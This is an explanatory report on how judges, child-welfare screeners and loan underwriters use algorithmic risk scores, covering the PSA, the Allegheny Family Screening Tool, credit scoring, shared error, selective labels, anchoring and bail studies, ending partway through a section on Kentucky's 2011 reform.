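# Judges, caseworkers and loan officers who are shown algorithmic risk scores

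## How risk scores enter bail, child-welfare and loan decisions

A risk score is a number or category, computed from recorded data, that estimates how likely a bad outcome is. American courts use risk scores to estimate whether an arrested person will miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. Child-welfare agencies use them to estimate whether a judge will later remove a child from home, and lenders use them to estimate whether a borrower will default. In courts and child-welfare agencies, an official considers the score with the rest of the file and makes the decision. Loan officers decide some loan applications the same way, and software decides the rest.

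Most risk-scoring instruments now used in criminal justice appear to rest on classical statistics, and machine-learning models are rare, according to *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on algorithms in criminal courts. In child welfare, the use of scores is still spreading. In May 2026, the federal Administration for Children and Families (ACF, 2026) announced $6 million for states, territories and tribes to pilot predictive analytics. Indiana is one of ten jurisdictions that will get roughly $600,000 each, according to the Indiana Department of Child Services' *DCS to receive grant from ACF* (2026).

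Every risk score is wrong about some people. An official who has seen the score may repeat its mistake, correct it, or correct it but make a new mistake on another case. To find out which happens, researchers compare unaided decisions, made by people who have not seen the score, with assisted decisions, made by people who have, and with score-alone decisions, which mechanically follow the agency's recommendation. An override is a human decision that departs from the recommendation.

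### Bail: the Public Safety Assessment

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a formula for scoring people awaiting trial. Researchers funded by the philanthropy Arnold Ventures built it from about 750,000 cases in roughly 300 jurisdictions and then tested it on another 500,000, according to the *PSA Research Summary* (2021). The summary comes from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), the initiative that supports courts in using the tool.

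The formula has nine inputs, and court staff can take all of them from administrative records without interviewing anyone:

- age at the current arrest
- whether the current offense is violent
- whether another charge was pending at the time of the arrest
- prior misdemeanor convictions
- prior felony convictions
- prior violent convictions
- failures to appear in court in the past two years
- older failures to appear
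- any earlier sentence to incarceration

The PSA produces three scores, and APPR's *How the PSA Works* lists the inputs to each. The score for failure to appear uses four: whether another charge was pending at the time of arrest, any prior conviction, recent missed court dates and older ones. The score for a new arrest uses seven inputs, and the score for a new violent arrest uses five. Race and gender are not inputs. The computer adds up the points for each score and converts the totals for missed court and new arrest to scales from 1 to 6, with 6 the highest risk. It converts the violence total to a flag that is either present or absent. Under APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022), staff may not calculate the scores by hand or combine them into one. The current charge affects only the violence flag, so a person with a clean record who is accused of a serious crime can get the lowest score on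 both scales.

Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020) watched bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, while running a randomized trial there from 2017 to 2019, and describe them in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*. A commissioner, a judicial officer who handles first appearances, saw 20 to 40 people in a session of 90 to 150 minutes, spending three to seven minutes on each. The commissioner had the charges and a sworn police affidavit on a desktop computer and could look up the person's court record. A prosecutor talked about the incident and the criminal history, and a public defender talked about home, family and work. In cases that the trial assigned to the score, the commissioner also had a printout with the PSA scores and a recommendation.

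He mainly chose between a signature bond, which requires a signed promise and no money up front, and a cash bond, which keeps the person in jail until the money is paid. Wisconsin law allows a person to be held without bond, but the process is so burdensome that nobody used it, and a high cash bond had the same effect.

The commissioner was free to ignore the recommendation, but it was hard to do so unnoticed. He usually mentioned the printout when he announced his decision, and he asked prosecutors why their request differed from it. If a case was about to close without anyone mentioning the printout, the staff member who had prepared it often spoke up. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) tabulates decisions from the same trial. The commissioner went against the recommendation in 232 of the 948 cases where he had the printout, about a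 quarter. In 162 of those, he ordered a signature bond when the recommendation was cash bail.

Other jurisdictions require more. In New Jersey, for example, a court that departs from the recommendation must explain why in the order releasing the defendant (Revised Statutes, 2021).

### A score is not a recommendation

Recommendations to the judge come from a local document separate from the PSA, which Dane County called a decision-making framework and APPR now calls a release conditions matrix. According to APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix*, judges, prosecutors, defense lawyers, jail staff and others start with a grid that has one PSA scale along each side, and fill in each box with the level of supervision they want for people with that pair of scores. Data can confirm or refute the risk estimate in a score, but the entry in a box is a policy choice that another county can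 make differently. Dane County had four recommendation levels, from a signature bond to cash bail above $2,500, whereas APPR advises jurisdictions to leave cash conditions out of the matrix.

A defendant's risk scores and the release recommendation can conflict. Hassan Travis, one of two defendants in the New Jersey Supreme Court case *State v. Jonathan Mercedes* (2018), had no prior convictions, pending charges or missed court dates. His PSA scores were 1 out of 6 for both missed court and new arrest. The recommendation was still against release, because the state's framework required that for any charge of first-degree robbery, whatever the scores. The trial judge ordered detention and cited the recommendation among the reasons. The Supreme Court then revised its rule so that a recommendation based only on the type of charge can no longer justify detention by itself, except for the few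 charges, such as murder, for which the statute presumes detention.

Jason Hanson, the commissioner who heard most of the Dane County cases, told Greiner and colleagues that he looked first at the missed-court score and the record behind it, then for a pending case, then at the new-arrest score. He called the PSA the best tool he had, but he gave much less weight to the framework's recommendation because he suspected that it came from a hurried debate about community standards and had little evidence behind it. A study that counts only agreement with the recommendation would classify such a judge as resisting the algorithm, even though he relies on its scores.

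Jonathan Mercedes, the other defendant in the New Jersey case, had two PSA reports, one of which counted an earlier shooting case as pending. The trial judge noticed that the case did not fit the definition of a pending charge, and the Supreme Court agreed with him. But the judge made several errors of his own at the same hearing. He treated two separate drug convictions as one, seemed to give little weight to nine missed court dates, and discounted the evidence on grounds that the Supreme Court found improper at that stage. The Supreme Court could not tell how much these errors had affected the outcome and sent the case back.

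### Child welfare: the Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) to help screen hotline calls since August 2016. When somebody calls to report suspected abuse or neglect, a call screener and a supervisor decide whether to send an investigator (screen the call in) or dismiss it (screen it out). The county has this choice only for "general protective services" reports, which made up 79% of referrals in 2017, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019).

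Screeners have the caller's account and records on everyone the report names, including past child-welfare cases and criminal history. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), a study of the tool's first years, reports that these records contain hundreds of data elements per referral, more than a worker can use systematically on each call. Screeners also have little time. The office makes more than 80 of these decisions a day, and *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with a similar tool, describes workers who decide "in a matter of minutes".

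The tool condenses the records into one number from 1 to 20. According to a 2024 review by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, developers started with nearly 77,000 referrals from 2010 to 2014 and 800 data features, and fitted a model to predict what happened to the children afterwards. The current version estimates the probability that a judge will order the child removed from home within two years. An earlier version also predicted whether someone would report the family again, but the county dropped that outcome because a repeat report can reflect things other than serious abuse.

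What the screener sees depends on the number:

| Score and household | What appears on the screen | Default decision |
|---|---|---|
| 18 to 20, with a child under 16 | the label "high-risk protocol", no number | screen in |
| 1 to 12, with all children 7 or older | the label "low-risk protocol", no number | screen out |
| All other referrals | the number itself | none |

In the top and bottom groups, the screen shows a recommendation instead of the score, so a screener cannot tell an 18 from a 20, or a 12 from a 1. To decide against the recommendation, a supervisor has to override the default, which supervisors do regularly. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services reported that between December 2016 and November 2018, when the rules were somewhat different, staff followed the default in 61% of the referrals that the system had marked for automatic screen-in.

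The score has no direct influence after that, because the investigator who visits the family never sees it, and neither do the caseworkers who later decide whether to open a case or ask a court to remove a child. This makes the Allegheny tool easier to study than a bail score, which prosecutors, defenders and later judges may all see.

### Lending: credit scores and automated underwriting

The credit score is the risk score most Americans know. The common FICO version, named after the Fair Isaac Corporation, runs from 300 to 850. A higher score means lower risk, whereas on the PSA and the Allegheny tool it means higher risk. The FICO score excludes income and is based on credit-bureau records of whether the person has paid on time, how much they owe, how long they have had credit, how much new credit they have sought, and what kinds of credit they use.

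A loan officer collects the mortgage application, and an underwriter, the employee who approves or refuses it, checks the credit report, income, savings, other debts and the value of the house. Most lenders also put the file through automated underwriting software. One such program, Desktop Underwriter from the mortgage company Fannie Mae, combines the credit history with the other facts and returns a recommendation, such as "Approve" or "Refer with Caution", rather than a risk score like the credit score.

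An underwriter has days or weeks to decide. Federal rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act give a lender 30 days from a completed application to notify the applicant, and refused applicants are entitled to the specific reasons. An underwriter may assess a "Refer with Caution" file by hand under stricter criteria, but the lender then forgoes the relief from certain guarantees to Fannie Mae that comes with an automated approval. Lenders call an approval below the cutoff a low-side override and a refusal above it a high-side override. They count both, and bank examiners review the counts because loosely supervised discretion can hide discrimination.

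Applications for credit cards and many small loans go to an underwriter only if they fall into a gray zone. Lending therefore has a large volume of real decisions made by score alone, which bail and child welfare lack.

### How accurate the scores are

Researchers usually grade risk scores by the area under the curve, or AUC. For a score that predicts missed court dates, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen released person who missed court had a higher score than a randomly chosen released person who did not, with ties counting as half. A score that is pure noise has an AUC of 0.5, and a score that ranks every such pair correctly has an AUC of 1.

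For pretrial tools, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2021 systematic review by Desmarais and colleagues, which found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73 across six instruments, including the PSA. Given one defendant who has the predicted outcome and one who doesn't, such a tool ranks them wrongly 27% to 36% of the time. This is well above chance but may be well short of the accuracy a layperson expects from an algorithm. For tools that courts use in sentencing, another review found AUCs from 0.57 to 0.75 in the larger studies.

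AUC is more useful than accuracy when the outcome is rare. If only 5% of released people commit a new offense, a tool that rates everyone as safe is 95% accurate but can't distinguish higher-risk people from lower-risk ones. But AUC measures only how well a tool ranks people by risk. A judge can't learn from it whether people with a score of 4 miss court 20% or 40% of the time, and few validation studies check this. It also can't determine where a county should draw the line between release and detention, which depends on how bad each kind of mistake is.

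### Why a person still decides

A judge may know things that are not among the score's inputs, which researchers call private information. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give remorse and a gang tattoo as examples. They add that demeanor and fatigue can also distract the judge, so the extra information comes with extra noise.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis argued before the Wisconsin Supreme Court that his sentencing judge had violated due process by using his scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool whose formula is a trade secret. The court upheld the sentence but ruled that a score may not determine whether a person goes to prison or for how long, and that the judge must give independent reasons for the sentence. It also ordered that reports containing COMPAS scores carry written warnings about the tool's limits. The court thus assumed that a judge who has seen the score and read a warning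 about it can use it only within these limits.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act rests on a similar assumption. For "high-risk" systems, which include software for judging people's creditworthiness and some tools for courts, the people overseeing them must be able to understand the system's limits and to disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the habit of following a machine's output instead of checking it against other evidence. These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU has postponed them, as The National Law Review (2026) reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The new dates are December 2, 2027, for uses that the Act lists by name, such as credit scoring, and August 2, 2028, for AI inside products already covered by EU safety law.

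### Shared error

A human check on a risk score is useful only if the person catches some of the score's mistakes. The important measure is therefore how often the score and the person get the same case wrong, which the usual accuracy figures do not show.

In an invented example, an official chooses between two options in each of 100 cases. The score is wrong in 30 of them. Without seeing the score, the official is also wrong in 30, including 12 where the score is wrong. After the agency starts showing the score, the official is still wrong in 30 cases, but the score is also wrong in 20 of them.

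| Of 100 invented cases | Official has not seen the score | Official has seen the score |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 52 | 60 |
| Only the score wrong | 18 | 10 |
| Only the official wrong | 18 | 10 |
| Both wrong (shared error) | 12 | 20 |
| Official and score agree | 64 | 80 |
| Official's accuracy | 70% | 70% |

With only two options, the official and the score agree whenever both are right or both are wrong, so agreement rises from 52 + 12 = 64 to 60 + 20 = 80, while accuracy stays the same. An evaluator who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the score had made no difference, even though the official had begun to copy it.

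Copying the score helped in some cases and hurt in others. Without the score, the official decided correctly in 18 of the 30 cases the score got wrong, but with it, in only 10. In the 70 cases the score got right, the official's mistakes fell from 18 to 10. The total number of mistakes stayed the same, but they affected different people. If the decision is about bail, the score causes some defendants to be jailed and others to be released.

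Some shared errors are normal even without copying. If the two sets of 30 errors were independent, chance would produce about nine shared errors (30% of 30), and cases that are hard for everyone push the number up. The evidence of copying is therefore the rise in shared errors from 12 to 20 after the score appears. To measure that rise, a researcher needs decisions from people who have not seen the score.

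### Cases without an outcome

In almost all the real evidence, the official's decision determines which outcomes anyone can see. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. The invented example leaves it out by assuming that somebody knows the right answer in all 100 cases.

Suppose ten defendants all have a missed-court score of 5, and the recommendation is to detain every one of them. The judge detains four and releases six, two of whom miss court. The records can't show whether the score was too harsh, because no one knows whether the four detained defendants would have come to court. A third of those released missed court, but the rate for all ten could have been as low as 20%, if all four would have come, or as high as 60%, if none would have. For the same reason, the records can't show whether the overrides were wise. If the four would have missed court, the judge detained the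 right people. If they would have come, the judge detained four people needlessly and released two who missed court.

Defendants whom a judge detains may not resemble those the judge releases, because the judge presumably had some reason for treating them differently. Published AUCs are uncertain for the same reason, since researchers can compute them only from people who were released. When a child-welfare screener dismisses a call, the county does not learn what an investigator would have found, and a lender does not learn whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Researchers can partly address this problem, for instance by randomizing which cases come with a score or by comparing strict judges with lenient ones.

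Even recorded outcomes are imperfect measures of what officials care about. The PSA's new-arrest score counts arrests, which depend on where the police are as well as on what the person did. It also treats a summons for a minor offense the same as a custodial arrest. Someone who fled the state and someone who mixed up the date both count as failing to appear if the court issued a warrant.

The Allegheny tool predicts whether a child will be removed from home, and critics have objected to this because caseworkers and a judge decide on removal. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page describes the score more loosely, as an estimate of the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm" within two years, although a child can suffer harm that no court hears of. In lending, default is closer to what the lender cares about, but it also depends on later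 events, such as a layoff, and on the interest rate the lender sets.

Officials also consider things that risk scores don't predict. A judge may release a low-paid worker who would lose his job in jail, accepting some risk that he will miss a hearing. A call screener may send an investigator because a family needs help it can get only through an open case. If the worker misses the hearing, or no judge removes the child from the home, the decision to override the score will look like a mistake in the data.

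## Three views of what human discretion does to a score's errors

People who study, sell or use risk scores disagree about what officials do with the scores' mistakes. Some researchers think officials copy the score and so repeat its errors. Courts, agencies and vendors tend to think officials know things about a case that the score leaves out, and will catch its errors. Several economists think officials mostly rely on their own judgment, whatever the score, and make mistakes that differ from one official to the next.

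What an agency should do depends on which view is right. If officials copy the score, keeping a person in charge gives little protection against its errors, and the agency should work on improving the score or stop using it. If officials correct the score's errors, they need time to read the file and freedom to depart from the recommendation. If they override the score for their own reasons, the agency may do better by making overrides harder.

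### Officials copy the score

Anchoring means being pulled toward a number by more than the information in it warrants. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave the classic demonstration in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They rigged a wheel of fortune to stop at 10 or 65, spun it, and asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number. Then they asked people to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw 10 and 45 among those who saw 65.

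A judge who moves toward a risk score may be right to do so, because the score carries information. In the classic anchoring experiment, people answered a question about the United Nations after seeing a number from a wheel of fortune. That number was irrelevant, so any movement toward it was a mistake. To show that judges are anchored, a researcher has to find that they move too far toward the score, or that they move toward it even when it is wrong.

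Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack tested legal professionals in *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences* (2006). In one experiment, participants read about a shoplifting case and threw a pair of dice to determine how many months in prison the prosecutor would demand. The experimenters had loaded the dice to total either 3 or 9. Participants who threw a 3 chose sentences averaging about five months, and those who threw a 9 chose about eight, though they knew the number was meaningless. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite the dice experiments and Bystranowski and colleagues' 2021 meta-analysis of experiments on legal decisions as evidence that jurors and professional judges are both susceptible to anchoring.

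Mussweiler and Strack propose that when people consider whether a number could be right, they think of facts that fit it. A bail judge who has just seen a high score might notice the old missed court date in the file before he notices the steady job. Reading more carefully might not correct this, because the score has already changed what stands out to him.

Judges in Maryland receive a worksheet with a recommended sentence, which they are free to ignore. In *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion* (2012), Shawn Bushway, Emily Owens and Anne Morrison Piehl found calculation errors in about a tenth of the recommendations. Sentences for drug and violent crimes moved partway toward the mistaken figure, but sentences for property crimes did not, perhaps because judges handle so many of those cases that they don't need the worksheet.

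The Maryland worksheet is closer to a courtroom risk score than a pair of dice is, but it still differs from one. A Maryland judge may follow the worksheet's recommendation because he believes sentences should be uniform, which is a reason rather than a bias. The worksheet and the dice also gave a number of months, the unit the judge had to answer in. A score of 4 out of 6 doesn't translate directly into a signature bond or a cash bond, so it may influence judges less. A recommendation such as "release" names the action, so it may influence judges more as the worksheet did.

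Automation bias arises when a judge relies on the machine and stops checking the file, which an anchored judge still works through. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. People who had the aid missed events that it failed to flag (omission errors) and did what it recommended even when their training and accurate instruments contradicted it (commission errors). A judge would make an omission error if a low score led him to skip a threat described in the police affidavit, and a commission error if he jailed someone because of a high score that the file plainly contradicts.

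Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite research finding that workload affects how strongly people respond to decision aids. Bail hearings and hotline screening both move fast, so the conditions for automation bias are present. *How Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Unfairness*, from the nonprofit Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), argues that judges often rely too much on scores, especially when pressed for time. However, it doesn't name the studies it refers to, and the evidence from courts is much less clear than this claim suggests.

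Ben Green makes the most developed argument against relying on human review in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world, 23 of which were laws or proposed laws. Some restrict fully automated decisions. Others stress that officials keep the discretion to depart from the algorithm, or require "meaningful" human input. Green compared the policies with research on how people use algorithms and concluded that people cannot reliably do what any of them require. Automation bias persists after training, and when people override an algorithm, they usually make the decision worse.

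Green thinks such policies can do harm as well as fail to help. An agency that might have rejected a faulty tool can adopt it on the grounds that a person will check it. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the caseworker who made the final decision. He proposes requiring an agency to justify in writing why it needs the algorithm, with evidence that the planned human review works, and then get public approval before using it.

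He argues that officials not only copy scores when the algorithm is wrong but also override it when it is right. Both can happen in the same office, and both make human review a poor safeguard. A rule that made overrides harder would reduce the harmful ones but make the copying worse. The EU AI Act's provision on awareness of automation bias deals only with copying, and it is doubtful that awareness will remove the bias if training doesn't.

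### Officials correct the score

Agencies and vendors often defend a score by saying that a person makes the final decision. Green documents this defense from Allegheny County, Northpointe (the company that sold COMPAS), and Arnold Ventures, the PSA's funder. He finds the same reasoning in Indiana and Wisconsin supreme court decisions that allowed judges to use scores in sentencing.

The strongest argument for their position starts with how little a score takes into account. The PSA has only nine inputs, whereas a bail judge has the rest of the file and hears from both lawyers. This information can also reveal mistakes in the records, as when a New Jersey judge spotted a wrongly counted charge in Jonathan Mercedes's report. Somebody had to look at the case to catch that error, because a better formula would have received the same wrong input.

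Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, found signs of such knowledge in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. They studied more than 22,000 bail decisions by 21 magistrates between 2020 and 2025. For each magistrate, they generated every simple decision tree that predicted the magistrate's rulings about as well as the best one did. A decision tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person has a pending case. The rulings that all of these trees got wrong made up between 2% and 33% of a magistrate's cases.

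The researchers read the hearing records and police forms for a sample of these unexplained rulings. In every one they found a data-entry or form error, a charge in another county that was missing from the data, or a detail that the magistrate had mentioned but the database had no field for. So magistrates respond to things that a score computed from the same data would miss. The researchers couldn't tell whether they respond well, because the study compared the trees with the magistrates' rulings and not with what the defendants did afterwards.

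Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write a score's prediction as f(X), where X is the recorded facts. They write a judge's prediction as g(X, U, ε), where U is the judge's private information, ε is noise, and g is the way the judge combines them. The judge can correct the score only if U helps predict the outcome beyond what X already predicts, and only if the judge gives U about the right weight without also giving weight to ε.

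A hypothetical example shows why the last two conditions matter. Suppose that 30% of defendants with a certain score miss court, and that a judge wants to jail only people whose risk is above 35%. Based on the score alone, she would release them all. In the courtroom she learns that half of them have steady jobs.

- If 20% of those with jobs miss court and 40% of the others do, she can jail the others and meet her own standard better than the score did.
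- If the rates are 28% and 32%, the information is genuine but useless to her, because everyone is still below 35%.
- If the rates are 28% and 32% but she believes they are 20% and 40%, she jails half the group by mistake.

In the last situation, the judge knows more than the score and still decides worse than she would have by following it.

Some evidence suggests that extra information doesn't make people better predictors than algorithms. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) asked people to predict whether defendants would reoffend. In one dataset, where participants learned after each answer whether they were right, they did about as well as the algorithms. The algorithms did better in three other datasets, especially when participants got no such feedback, and judges normally get no prompt feedback either. The algorithms also did better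 when the researchers supplied more risk factors. But these were recorded facts, which an algorithm can use as well as a person can, while defenders of human review have in mind knowledge that only the person has.

Judges also seem to use less of their information than they think. In 1975 Ebbesen and Konecni found that judges who claimed to weigh many factors when setting bail relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. In a 2001 experiment by Dhami and Ayton, a rule that used only two factors best described 75.5% of participants' bail decisions. Someone who decides on one or two facts can still make good decisions, but is unlikely to be adjusting the score for the particulars of each case. A study of bail judges by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang suggests that a minority do have knowledge that makes their overrides better than the algorithm.

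### Officials go their own way

The case that human judgment mostly adds error comes largely from New York City. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues studied arrests there between 2008 and 2013, about 758,000 of which led to a bail decision. They trained an algorithm on released defendants to predict who would miss court. It builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. New York law required bail judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would not return, so the algorithm was predicting roughly what the judges were supposed to predict.

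To compare the two, the researchers had to get around the selective labels problem. New York's court schedules assign cases to judges almost at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants but release different shares of them. The researchers started with defendants whom lenient judges had released, whose outcomes were therefore on record, and had the algorithm select the riskiest of them for jail until the jailing rate matched that of a stricter judge. They then compared how often the remaining defendants missed court with how often the stricter judge's released defendants did.

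The algorithm did much better than the strict judges. The most often quoted figures come from a simulation of the whole system, which also needed assumptions about people whom even the lenient judges had jailed. In the simulation, the city could have cut crime (mainly missed court dates) by up to 24.7% with no change in the number of people jailed, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. The algorithm could achieve these simulated gains while reducing racial disparities.

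Judges released nearly half of the defendants in the riskiest 1%, and 56% of those released missed court. Stricter judges jailed additional people from all levels of risk, rather than just the next-riskiest. Judges were too ready to release high-risk people whose current charge was minor and to jail low-risk people whose current charge was serious.

Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behavior. If judges had been making good use of private information, the model should have done worse than they did, because it had only the recorded facts, but it did better. Apparently the part of their decisions that the model couldn't predict contained more noise than useful knowledge. This is the strongest evidence in the study against the view that officials correct scores, though it describes judges on average, and a few may have been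 using their knowledge well.

The study does not show what happens when judges see a score, because no judge was given the algorithm's predictions. The gains would appear only if judges followed them. The judges also already had some help from the nonprofit New York City Criminal Justice Agency, which gave them release recommendations based on a points scale. The algorithm is more complex than the formulas most courts have, and a simpler score might beat the judges by less, or not at all.

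A critic can also object that the judges may have been pursuing their own aims. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, devised a test that allows for this. It finds a mistake only if no combination of preferences and private information would make a judge's decisions reasonable.

Suppose a strict judge jails 20 of 100 defendants from a low-risk group, and 8 of the 80 she releases miss court. The most lenient judges, who get similar defendants, jail only 4 of every 100, and 10 of the 96 they release miss court. Even if all 4 they jail would have missed court if released, at most 14 of every 100 such defendants would do so. So at most 14 − 8 = 6 of the strict judge's 20 jailed defendants, or 30%, would have missed court.

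The same judge releases half of a high-risk group, and 50% of the people she releases miss court. If she accepts a 50% risk there, she has no reason to jail people whose average risk is at most 30%. Private information could explain which members of each group she released, but it can't justify jailing the lower-risk people, because if she used it correctly, she would estimate a higher risk for everyone she jailed than for everyone she released. She might care differently about the two groups, for example because one is younger, so the test compares only groups that are alike in whatever the researcher assumes could affect her preferences.

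Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, applied the test to the 25 judges with the most cases in the same New York data. Their decisions covered about 243,000 cases, with at least 5,000 for each judge. The results depended on what the researchers let the judges care about:

| What may affect the judge's preferences | Judges who fail the test | Judges who fail after a correction for running 25 tests |
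|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the defendant | 48% | 24% |
| Race | 48% | 24% |
| Race and age | 48% | 20% |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 56% | 32% |

The usual summary, that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting risk, uses the lowest figure in the table, which is five of the 25 judges. This figure is a minimum because the test resolves doubt in judges' favor wherever possible, so a judge who passes may still be making mistakes. When the researchers counted new arrests as well as missed court dates, at least 64% of the judges failed the test.

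These judges reacted too little to risk, treating the lowest-risk and highest-risk defendants more alike than the records justified. Each judge who failed had their largest violation among the four riskiest or least risky tenths of defendants, and every judge passed when the researchers tested only the tenths in between. If that holds elsewhere, a score would help judges most in the cases that look easiest from their records.

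The result depends on the assumption about preferences. Rambachan and Ludwig concede that something missing from the data, such as a defendant's family circumstances, could both raise the risk of a missed hearing and make jail seem worse to the judge. This might be true of a defendant who looks after small children. A judge who released such people would be making a choice about values, which the test could mistake for a bad prediction. Replacing the judges who failed the test with a statistical rule also gave results that were no better, or were worse, for a middle range of assumptions about how bad it is to jail someone needlessly.

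The Harris County study adds evidence that decisions depend on who makes them. Manchanda and colleagues matched cases with similar records and found that a single magistrate gave similar cases the same ruling 76% of the time, compared with about 55% for two different magistrates. One pair of magistrates disagreed in 94% of cases involving people aged 24 or younger. Some of the disagreement must come from facts that the records leave out, but such facts affect a single magistrate's cases too. If magistrates get similar mixes of cases, the drop from 76% to 55% is due to the magistrates.

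Inconsistency of this kind can also be unfair. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) estimate in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* that about two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants in New York City comes from the disparate impact of release decisions rather than from differences in risk. In Rambachan and Ludwig's data, most of the judges who failed the test made their clearest mistakes on Black defendants. Officials who depart from a score may reintroduce such differences into a process the score was supposed to make more uniform.

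All of this evidence is about how judges decide, and we can learn little from it about how a score changes their decisions. For criminal courts, the best summary of how scores affect decisions is Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's 2026 review. They conclude that scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, that judges often override them, and that there is no evidence that judges rely on them too much. The studies on this question include the Dane County trial, which found no significant change in judges' error rates, and a 2019 meta-analysis of 22 observational studies by Viljoen and colleagues. The meta-analysis found small reductions in jailing and reoffending after courts adopted scores, but it rated more than half of the studies at serious risk of bias.

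The review's conclusion fits the view that officials go their own way, but it doesn't rule out copying. For example, a judge's decisions might differ from the recommendation in 40% of cases when he doesn't see it and in 25% when he does. He still overrides it often, but seeing it has moved him a long way toward the score. Copying can also leave error rates unchanged. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that good studies cover only a few tools, mostly in the United States, and that their own literature search was not exhaustive. They leave open whether a better tool would have a larger effect.

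### What each view predicts

Each of the three views can be true of different officials, or of the same official on different days. A judge might copy the score for routine charges and ignore it when the case is in the news. Researchers call this selective adherence, meaning that people follow a score in some cases but not others for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Overall, though, the views lead to predictions that differ sharply on some points. Cases in which the score is wrong are the best test of the views, since officials who copy a good score and officials who check it carefully will both agree with it most of the time.

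| | Officials copy the score | Officials correct the score | Officials go their own way |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far do decisions move toward the score? | Far, even when the score adds little information, and further when time is short | Toward it in ordinary cases, but not when the official knows something important that it leaves out | Only a little, and by different amounts for different officials |
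| What happens when the score is wrong? | Officials who have seen it make the same mistake more often than those who have not | Officials notice many of the mistakes, so shared errors rise little or not at all | Seeing the score changes little; officials are right or wrong about as often as they would have been without it |
| Do overrides beat the score? | Overrides are too rare to fix many mistakes, whether or not they are good ones | Yes, because officials override when they have relevant knowledge | No, overrides do no better than the recommendation and often do worse |
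| Is use of the score even-handed? | Yes, but any bias in the score passes into the decisions | Yes, because differences in treatment reflect relevant facts about the case | No, the outcome depends on which official gets the case and on features such as race or the current charge |

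## How far judges move toward a score in Kentucky and Virginia

Legislators in Kentucky and Virginia introduced risk scores in courts statewide to reduce the number of people in jail and prison. In both states, judges received a recommendation for leniency toward the lowest-risk groups but kept the final decision. Researchers used court records from before and after each change to estimate how far judges moved toward the recommendations and how long the effect lasted.

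### Kentucky's 2011 reform

Courts in Kentucky have used risk scores in bail decisions since 1976, according to *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. Until 2011, a judge could set bail without hearing the score. House Bill 463, which took effect that June, made the score a required part of the phone call between the judge and the pretrial officer, a court employee who interviews people after arrest. The bill also recommended that judges set no money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk. A judge who disagreed had to give a reason, but a few words such as "flight risk" were enough.

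Megan Stevenson, an economist and legal scholar, published the first study of the reform in 2018. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) give the main figures in a brief for the American Constitution Society. If judges had always followed the recommendation, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial would have risen by 37 percentage points. Instead it rose by four points, from 63% to 67%, and within a couple of years it was lower than before the reform.

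Some judges waived money bail for more than 70% of low- and moderate-risk defendants, while others almost never did. The median judge waived it for 37%, overriding the recommendation to waive bail about two times in three.

Releases may have later fallen for reasons other than judges losing interest in the score. House Bill 463 had about 110 sections, one of which required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanors. Fewer minor cases would then have reached a judge, and the remaining defendants would have been harder to release. Release rates also depend on whether defendants can pay bail, which a judge doesn't control. Researchers therefore have to look at bail decisions to see how judges responded to the recommendation.

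### Separating the recommendation from the score

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied about 131,000 first bail decisions by Kentucky district judges. She used only cases from March 2011 to June 2013, when the state's risk score formula did not change, and excluded offenses for which police were supposed to start issuing citations.

The formula had twelve yes-or-no questions worth up to 24 points in total. A pending case added seven points, for example, and prior misdemeanor convictions added two. A score of 0 to 5 was low risk, 6 to 13 was moderate, and 14 to 24 was high. The judge heard only the risk level and decided within a few minutes.

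The new recommendation covered low- and moderate-risk cases, which were about 90% of the total. Before the reform, judges had required no money bail in only 32% of cases. To match what judges were already doing, the legislature would have had to recommend leniency for scores below 4 instead of below 14. The formula was the same with either cutoff, and legislators chose one that would push judges toward leniency.

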